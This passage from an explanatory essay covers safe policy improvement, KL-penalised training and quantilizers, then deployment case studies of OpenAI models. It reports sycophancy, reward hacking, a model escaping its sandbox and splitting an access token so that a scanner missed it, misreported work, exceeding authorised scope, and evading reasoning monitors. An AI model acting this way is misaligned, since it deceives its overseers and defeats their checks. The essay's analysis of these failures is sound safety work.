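The two objectives select the same policy if the baseline's return is known, but can select different ones if it is ambiguous, as it was for the hospital that had just made B its standard treatment. The hospital would switch back to A if it maximised worst-case reward. It would keep B if it maximised worst-case improvement, because the condition for switching would then be the same as in Bewley's inertia.

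A designer could add a test to the worst-case reward rule that accepts a new policy only if its lowest possible return exceeds the baseline's highest. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can miss real improvements. In their example, the baseline makes a small mistake in a well-understood state, then the right choice in a state where the outcome could be anything from −10 to 10. A new policy corrects the mistake and gains 1, but the test rejects it because the uncertainty in the second state puts its lowest possible return below the baseline's highest.

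| | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −10 | 10 |
| New policy | −9 | 11 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although the new policy is better by 1 under every model. Comparing the policies under the same model removes the uncertainty they share.

Randomising can help here too. In another of the paper's examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under one model and by 0 under the other, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of ½.

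The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove. Their practical algorithm assumes that the agent knows exactly where the baseline's own actions lead. Laroche and colleagues object that this assumption removes all caution when the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, because the algorithm then treats every estimate as exact.

### Testing a whole policy

Another approach tests a finished policy before anyone uses it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability δ. Their algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. If the minimum is the current policy's performance, the rule is

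adopt the new policy if its lower confidence bound exceeds the current policy's performance, and otherwise keep the current policy

Their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), calculates such a lower bound from logs of other policies. The usual method reweights the records, much as policy control does. It needs no model of the environment, but it becomes unreliable over long sequences of choices. If the logged policy took the new policy's action a tenth of the time at each of three steps, only one record in 1,000 would follow the new policy throughout. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the number of steps.

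Repeating the test also increases the risk of accepting a bad policy. The original paper put the probability of doing so at least once in k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and gives no protection after 20. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses this kind of rule repeatedly and expects performance to rise with each update, but a 95% test at each update doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole sequence. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten rounds, the designer could set δ to 0.005 in each, which raises the trials needed in the doctor's example from about 17 to about 30.

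The test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Suppose the clinic's old policy gave B to 10% of patients, and B succeeded for 40 of 50 younger patients and 4 of 5 older ones. This evidence supports switching only the younger patients to B. But a candidate policy that gives B to everyone might pass because of the younger patients' records, which would switch the older patients too, or it might fail, which would leave the younger patients on A.

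### Copying the baseline where records are few

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method Laroche and colleagues introduced, makes the change state by state. The designer chooses a threshold N. The agent then does the following:

1. It counts how often the logs contain each action in each state.
2. If an action has fewer than N records in a state, it copies the baseline's probability of taking that action there.
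3. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. It recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats step 3 until the policy stops changing.

With N = 20, the clinic gives B to all younger patients. It continues to give B to 10% of older patients and A to the other 90%, so it still collects evidence about B in that group. A variant lets the agent take an action with few records less often than the baseline did, but never more often. Under this variant, the clinic could stop giving B to older patients after a few bad results, and later logs would contain no new evidence about B in that group.

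Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the return of the new policy falls short of the baseline's by at most

(4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)) − estimated improvement

where V is the largest possible return and γ is the discount factor. The guarantee covers the original version but not the variant.

The bound is far too loose to set the threshold in practice. In the grid experiment, the baseline had a return of 0.4, the best policy 0.6, and γ was 0.95. Even if the estimated improvement were the full 0.2, guaranteeing no loss with 95% confidence would take a threshold of about 8 million records. The experiments used thresholds of around 5 to 20, so the evidence that those values are safe is empirical.

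That evidence is fairly strong for small problems. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of logs for the grid and averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning sometimes produced terrible policies even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. SPIBB matched or beat the baseline, except for slight losses when the threshold was low and there were only ten logged episodes. In randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, every method except SPIBB failed in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline and little data, SPIBB was too cautious and ordinary learning did better. Of the two SPIBB variants, the one without a guarantee was usually safer, except when a random policy had collected the logs.

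*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that guaranteeing improvement under every plausible model takes a substantial amount of data, and describes SPIBB as a practical alternative. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) aims to reduce that amount by using known structure. Petrik and colleagues' battery-trading experiment shows why this can work. The physics of charging was known, so the agent had to estimate only how prices moved among 10 levels, instead of the effects of 1,000 combinations of state and action.

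### Less pessimism, and trials afterwards

Researchers in 2026 have tried to keep the protection of pessimism while losing less reward. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapt conservative Q-learning to use several logged steps at a time. This brings its estimates closer to the true value of the logged policy, which reduces underestimation. They prove that the new policy performs at least as well as the logged one, and report consistently better results than single-step methods on a standard set of benchmarks. Extra pessimism can still help in some places. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a pessimistic auxiliary policy improved other offline methods on benchmarks.

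If the agent can later run trials, the same pessimism hinders exploration. After 4 successes in 5 trials, B's lower bound is 0.25 and its upper bound is 1. An agent that keeps using the lower bound stays with A, while one that switches to the upper bound, which UCB uses, tries B.

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds a similar problem in neural networks, even in methods with no explicit penalty. It attributes the problem to the many poor episodes in logs, whose low returns spread backwards through the value estimates. The estimates stayed low when agents carried them into online training. Agents that kept only the pretrained policy and learned new value estimates improved them quickly and made smaller errors. However, discarding the old estimates also loses what they had captured about bad actions, which may be acceptable in a simulator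 but not in a clinic.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that online training should preserve whichever performs better, the agent's pretrained policy or its logged data, while leaving the agent enough freedom to learn. Their predictions agreed strongly with the results in 45 of 63 cases and were the opposite in 3. The other 15 cases fit neither description, so the rule is a useful starting point for choosing a method, but the method still needs to be tested.

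## Limiting how far an update moves the policy

A clinic with two treatments can count how often it has given each one. A language model chooses among so many responses that almost all of them have a count of zero, so a rule based on counts would leave the model unchanged. Designers of such systems usually let training raise the estimated reward but require the new policy to stay close to an earlier one, regardless of how much evidence there is about each action.

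### Small steps from the latest policy

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a large change can backfire. An agent's value estimates may be accurate on average but wrong in a few states. If it switches everywhere to the action that looks best, its performance can fall sharply, partly because the new policy leads to states the old one seldom visited. Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the two policies:

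π_new(a) = (1 − α) · π(a) + α · π′(a)

Here π is the current policy, π′ is the proposed one, and α is the share of choices that follow the proposal. Let G be the average advantage of the proposed actions over the current ones in the states the current policy visits. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the discount factor is γ, setting α = (1 − γ)G/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least G²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and G = 0.1, the agent follows the proposal in one choice out of 400, and the guaranteed gain is only 0.00125.

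The agent estimates G from new trials before each update and stops when G is too small to distinguish from error. With high probability, every update improves the policy and the process ends within 72R²/ε² rounds, where ε is the error the designer tolerates in choosing proposals. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 rounds.

These trials require the agent to restart from states the designer selects, which rules out irreversible traps but makes exploration much easier. In one of Kakade and Langford's examples, an agent acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach a goal 50 states away, because two of its three actions lead backwards. Language models can restart easily, since a program can continue a text from any point. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use conservative policy iteration to analyse a method in which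 the model identifies the faulty step in a failed solution and tries several continuations from there. This method consistently outperformed both a standard training method and restarts from random steps. However, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration keeps the guarantee at every step when the value function is approximated, for example by a neural network.

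Trust region methods replace the mixing share with a limit on distance. In trust region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, each update maximises the estimated improvement while keeping the average KL divergence from the previous policy below a fixed value. Their simpler successor from 2017, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities. For an action with estimated advantage Â, PPO maximises the average of

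min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is now the width of the range. With ε = 0.2, raising a promising action's probability by more than 20% earns no further credit. Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but does not strictly prevent one.

PPO measures each change from the latest policy, so small steps can add up. If a clinic gives treatment B to 1% of patients and each round multiplies that share by 1.2, B reaches about 80% of patients after 24 rounds.

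### The penalised optimum

Training from human feedback often adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed baseline. People compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, called a reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, maximising the score alone may lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically maximise

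average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the baseline, β sets the strength of the penalty, and

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The baseline is often the model after training on example responses. The reward usually comes at the end of a response, while each token (a word or part of a word) incurs a penalty of about β times the logarithm of its probability ratio.

For a single choice, a short calculation gives the best policy. Let Z = Σ π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the estimated reward of action a, and define

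π*(a) = π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β) / Z

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(a) turns the objective into

β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. The best policy's probabilities are therefore the baseline probabilities, each multiplied by e^(r(a)/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, uses this solution to analyse how a model can learn to forget selected data.

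Suppose the clinic's baseline gives B to 1% of patients and A to the rest, the estimated success rates are 0.8 for B and 0.5 for A, and β = 0.1. The penalised policy multiplies the odds of B against A by e^((0.8 − 0.5)/0.1) = e³, or about 20. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 20:99, so 17% of patients get B, compared with 100% without the penalty.

### When each result becomes the next baseline

B's share stays at 17% however often the clinic repeats the calculation with a fixed baseline, but if each new policy becomes the next baseline, B's odds rise by another factor of 20 every time. The table also shows what the overall success rate would be if the estimate is wrong and B works for only 30% of patients.

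| Updates | Share given B | KL from previous policy | KL from original baseline | Success rate if B works for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.97 | 3.20 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.17 | 4.48 | 0.30 |

The divergences of the three steps add up to 1.47, but the final policy has a divergence of 4.48 from the original. Limiting each step therefore does not keep the total change within the sum of those limits, as it would with an ordinary distance. Making n updates with β produces the same policy as a single update with β/n, so three updates at β = 0.1 have the same result as one at β = 0.033.

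This drift happens only if the estimate stays wrong. If the clinic treated 1,000 patients after the first update and recorded the results, about 170 of them would get B, and a success rate of 30% would be obvious, so the first update would serve as a trial. But a reward model that overrates a certain kind of response will keep overrating it, however many such responses the policy produces, unless people judge them too.

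### Penalising the agent or an adversary

Decision theorists use a KL penalty for a different purpose. In the multiplier preferences of the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the agent has a reference model q but imagines an adversary that can replace it with a worse model p at a cost:

V(a) = min over p of [ E_p[U(a)] + θ · KL(p‖q) ]

The adversary's best choice is proportional to q · e^(−U/θ). Apart from the minus sign, this has the same form as the penalised policy.

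Suppose the adversary can shift the doctor's weights on B's two possible success rates, 0.3 and 0.8, which start out equal. With θ = 0.2, it raises the weight on the lower rate to 92%. Including the penalty for shifting the weights, B is worth 0.42, so the doctor stays with A. The smooth ambiguity criterion with λ = 5 gave B the same value, because in this case the two rules agree whenever λ = 1/θ.

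| | Multiplier preferences | KL-penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty limits | the adversary's choice of model | the agent's choice of policy |
| Result of a very weak penalty | maxmin, so A | highest estimated reward, so B |
| Result of a very strong penalty | expected utility, so B | the baseline policy |

Weakening the penalty thus makes an agent with multiplier preferences more cautious and a KL-penalised agent less cautious. The ambiguity-averse doctor prefers A because its success rate is known, while the policy penalty favours A only because the baseline uses it. If a hospital had just made B its standard treatment for 99% of patients, the penalty would favour B, much as Bewley's inertia would.

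### Robustness to changes in the reward

A policy penalty is still equivalent to a kind of worst-case reasoning, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show. They imagine an adversary that subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action. For a single choice, maximising the penalised reward is the same as solving

max over π, min over Δ, of E_π[r(a) − Δ(a)]

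where the adversary may use any Δ that satisfies

Σ π₀(a) · e^(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

The worst case for a given policy is Δ(a) = β · ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). The adversary lowers the reward of actions the policy favours more than the baseline does and raises the reward of the others. In the clinic, B's reward falls from 0.8 to about 0.517 and A's rises from 0.5 to the same value, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the policy earns at least 0.517 on average under every reward change in the set.

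However, the set leaves out the error that worries the doctor. A's success rate is known to be 0.5, so the relevant changes have Δ(A) = 0. The constraint then becomes 0.99 + 0.01 · e^(Δ(B)/β) ≤ 1, which allows no reduction in B's reward. The guarantee therefore covers a fall in B's reward only when A's reward rises. If B really works for 30% of patients, the policy earns 0.466, well below the guarantee.

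Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could translate uncertainty about its reward into such a penalty, for instance when it learns from human preferences. The designer would have to make the penalty reflect the evidence, because the set of reward changes depends only on the baseline and β. As with a fixed α in conservative Q-learning, more trials with the same success rate make no difference unless the designer reduces β. The designer could also replace the estimate with a lower confidence bound. With Hoeffding's bound from the previous section, B's share would be below 0.1% after 4 successes in 5 trials and about 6% after 80 in 100. With more trials it could approach 17%, but it could exceed that only if β also fell or the success rate turned out higher. The count-based method of Laroche and colleagues, by contrast, stops copying the baseline once an action has enough records.

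The penalty for an action that the baseline never takes would be infinite, so the agent never tries one. Prinster and colleagues' policy control also rules out such actions. This is useful if the action is dangerous, but it can also make a certainty trap permanent.

### Quantilizers

The KL penalty limits change on average, whereas a quantilizer caps it for each action. The quantilizer ranks actions by estimated utility, keeps the top share q of the baseline's probability, and draws an action at random from that part. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for agents whose utility function leaves out some of what their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

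No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. For any hidden cost C(a) that is never negative, this gives

E_quantilizer[C] ≤ E_baseline[C] / q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the baseline's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know the cost. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. In the clinic, q = 0.1 gives B to 10% of patients and q = 0.01 gives it to everyone.

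KL-penalised training has a similar but much weaker bound. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action can become up to e^(1/β) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1.

As MIRI points out, quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the baseline. Repeated updates weaken the bound in the same way. If the clinic uses each quantilized policy as the next baseline, B goes from 1% to 10% and then to 100%.

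The cap also limits useful behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a quantilizer that samples several outputs from a model of good people and returns the best. The paper notes that a single sample is very unlikely to take over the world, but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare under the baseline. If one attempt in a million solves the problem, q must be near one in a million to make success likely, and the expected cost can then grow by a factor of up to a million.

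Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers estimates that leave out benefits as well as costs. If the estimate leaves out only costs, and these average at most k in the baseline demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus k/q. If the estimate can also leave out benefits of any size, the quantilizer loses this guarantee, and only imitating the demonstrations still has one. For example, if A relieves pain but the clinic records only cures, a quantilizer that drops A because of its lower cure rate loses the pain relief.

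Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel and stay upright. The others involved a car between two hills and a pinball game that players could exploit by trapping the ball. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning earned high stated rewards but performed badly on the true objective, and quantilizers did better. However, quantilizers substantially outperformed plain imitation only on the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The programs had to learn the demonstrators' policy from a limited number of examples, and the theorem does not cover errors from that step.

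### When the baseline imitates people

A language model's baseline usually comes from training on human text, so it only approximates how people behave. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell argue that keeping an agent close to such a baseline may not keep it close to the people the baseline imitates.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose people never use a dangerous treatment C, but the imitator uses it 0.5% of the time. KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.005, so the imitator looks accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from it. But KL(agent‖people) is infinite, because the agent sometimes uses C and people never do.

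Their main theorem concerns unfamiliar situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as someone being about to email the White House for the first time. The argument has four steps:

1. Every model of people has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until E happens and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards.
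2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, D, which it needs to describe E, the reward and the search for a high-reward policy. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−D) times the original model's.
3. Data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. Once E happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of roughly 2^(−D) or more. The agent can then follow that policy for the rest of its life at a total KL cost of about D bits.

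If D is 20, the total KL divergence is about 14 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, a similar twin predicted disaster after E, which deterred the agent from causing E. Here, the twin makes reward-seeking behaviour after E look less unusual than it is.

More training data helps very little, because as events accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. A different measure of distance might not solve the problem either. With a limit on total variation distance, which measures differences in probability without logarithms, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise the flawed reward, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

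The theorem shows that a harmful policy can exist within a KL limit, but does not show that training would find it, so the paper includes an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. One copy played a student, and an agent based on the same model learned to play a teacher. Another network rated how positive the student's replies were, and this rating was the agent's reward. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it either became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy or prevented the agent from learning. The researchers instead gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

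With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a few turns, the baseline assigned silence a higher probability. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence with moderate success. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, although the same budget then allowed less change per token.

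GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always behave in a way that the baseline would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 of the real training conversations. They therefore infer that the agent is further from people than from the baseline that imitates them, though they did not measure this directly.

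The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget to switch to simple, un-humanlike behaviour. The paper acknowledges that it does not confirm the full theorem, because neither the language model nor its training was powerful enough. Also, silence received a high reward only because of how this reward function scored empty replies.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of people. If three such models put the chance of using C at 0%, 0.5% and 1%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action, so any limit on KL divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence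 from people.

The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which proves that the imitator needs only limited help and that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. This imitator is intractable, so the 2024 paper suggests an ensemble of models as a possible first step towards an approximation. It expresses reluctance to recommend the ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic.

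### The penalty in recent training

Developers have disagreed since 2025 about whether to keep the penalty when training language models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system, drops it, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. DAPO also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. This removes one reason for the penalty, because the policy no longer has a reward model whose errors it could exploit. The rule still rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

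*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reported the opposite result. Training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this, though the paper says that this may be specific to its task. With a β that small, a reward difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response by e³⁰⁰⁰, so the penalised optimum is almost the same as the unpenalised one. The penalty probably helped by stabilising training rather than by changing the optimum. The model also learned unintended ways to earn reward, such as leaving its reasoning section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses included more empty sections.

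Other training methods keep the penalty but change the baseline. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a KL penalty maintained variety in the model's outputs more strongly and stably than the other adjustments tested. It suggests that arguments for removing the penalty often apply to models that have not yet learned from example responses. As training continued, however, the penalty came to dominate the objective and updates became smaller, so the researchers periodically replaced the baseline with a recent copy of the model.

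*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also limits how far an update moves the policy, while rewarding shorter reasoning. If the policy changes too quickly, it can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The moving baseline prevents large, sudden changes but allows gradual ones.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares moving the baseline with weakening the penalty. In round i, one version used the latest policy as its baseline, while another kept the original baseline and divided β by i. The two have the same optimum if every earlier round reached its own optimum, as in the clinic's calculation. In the experiment, dividing β by i did better than keeping it fixed, but moving the baseline did better still. The paper attributes this difference to the penalty keeping the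 policy near the region where the reward model proved good in the previous round.

Training for more steps before each move of the baseline also gave a better balance between KL divergence and "gold" reward, a separate score that stands in for true quality. This result supports moving the baseline only if the reward model stays accurate near each new baseline. Developers can check this by asking people to judge the new model's responses before making it the next baseline.

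## Deployed AI systems across many updates

When a developer replaces one AI model with another, the model already in use corresponds to treatment A. The developer knows from daily use how it behaves and how people respond to it, but has only test results for the new one. A doctor may use the same treatment for decades, but AI models seldom stay in use that long. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several updates to its GPT-6 models in October 2026. Each version has little time to build up a record, so it matters a lot how the developer decides whether the next one is ready.

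### What each stage of a release shows

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company checks ChatGPT updates. Staff run the new model on prepared questions and tasks ("offline" tests), and experienced testers talk to it. If the results look good, OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users and compares their responses with those of other users (an A/B test). It then releases the model to everyone, monitors how people use it, and can restore the old version.

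| Stage | What the developer observes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | answers to prepared questions and tasks | how users respond, and any behaviour the tests don't cover |
| Expert use | testers' impressions | how common a problem is |
| Limited release | ratings, preferences and usage in a small group | rare failures and slow effects |
| Wider release with monitoring | the same data from many more people | how those people would have responded to another version |
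| Rollback | new data on the old version | how the withdrawn version would have done later |

Developers can give a new model requests that people sent to an old one, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use. This shows how the new model answers but not how users would respond, because the next message in the log is a reply to the old model's answer. To find that out, developers have to let some people use the new model.

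Releasing an updated model to a small share of users is a form of safe exploration, because it tests the model while limiting the loss if the model is worse. If 1% of users get a model that is half as useful as the current one, average usefulness falls by only 0.5%.

Tests on small groups can miss rare failures. If 10,000 test conversations contain no failures of some kind, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Even with one conversation per person, that rate would mean 150,000 failures a week.

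### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

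The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The checks before release gave conflicting results:

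- Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests for deciding on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In the A/B test, the users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

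OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem, because it would only have shown more precisely that users liked the model. In an earlier statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People can rate an answer at once but may not learn for months whether it was good advice, and OpenAI did not see those later results.

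The rollback ended the behaviour within days but could not reverse decisions users had already made on the model's advice. OpenAI gives no rate of sycophantic answers for either version, so its account does not show how much less sycophantic the restored version was.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a release on the basis of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even if A/B results look good. This is closer to a worst-case rule because one bad signal can outweigh several good ones. It also rejects more good updates. If any of ten independent checks can block a release, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good updates, together they reject about 40% of them.

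### A model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model designed to work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this limited use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), but this one often looked for a way out.

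In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's own instructions were to publish results on GitHub, which is public, and the model followed those instead after spending an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the scanner could not detect the whole token.

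OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to retain instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to check it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

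The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again, and tests based on known failures provide little information about new ones. Monitoring can also miss actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review that year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

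Pausing access could not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it. More generally, The Straits Times reports that exploration during training and evaluation reached real outside systems in 2026, and that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

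*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after another incident in September and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Blocking access makes training safer, but the developer then has to learn later how the model behaves with access.

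### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

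This decision is not evidence of ambiguity aversion. OpenAI's test results showed that the new model was worse in ways the company cared about, so a developer maximizing expected utility with the same priorities could have made the same choice. Ambiguity aversion would be a more plausible explanation if uncertainty about the results led a developer to withhold a model that looked better on average. OpenAI did the opposite with the GPT-4o update, which it released despite its testers' doubts.

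Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, reward the correct behaviour in further training and use the same base model for later GPT-6 models. In October it released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI said this model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose obstacles honestly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

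GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. These results come from OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model was also worse at resisting attempts to bypass its rules in early tests, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses and said it was investigating the omissions.

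OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, but released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known decline in the same area. The release standard therefore allows a model to get worse in some respects. Determining whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra would require both models' scores on the same test.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so offline results provide less evidence about deployment. Developers then have to rely more on limited releases and monitoring the model's actions.

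### How much language-model agents explore

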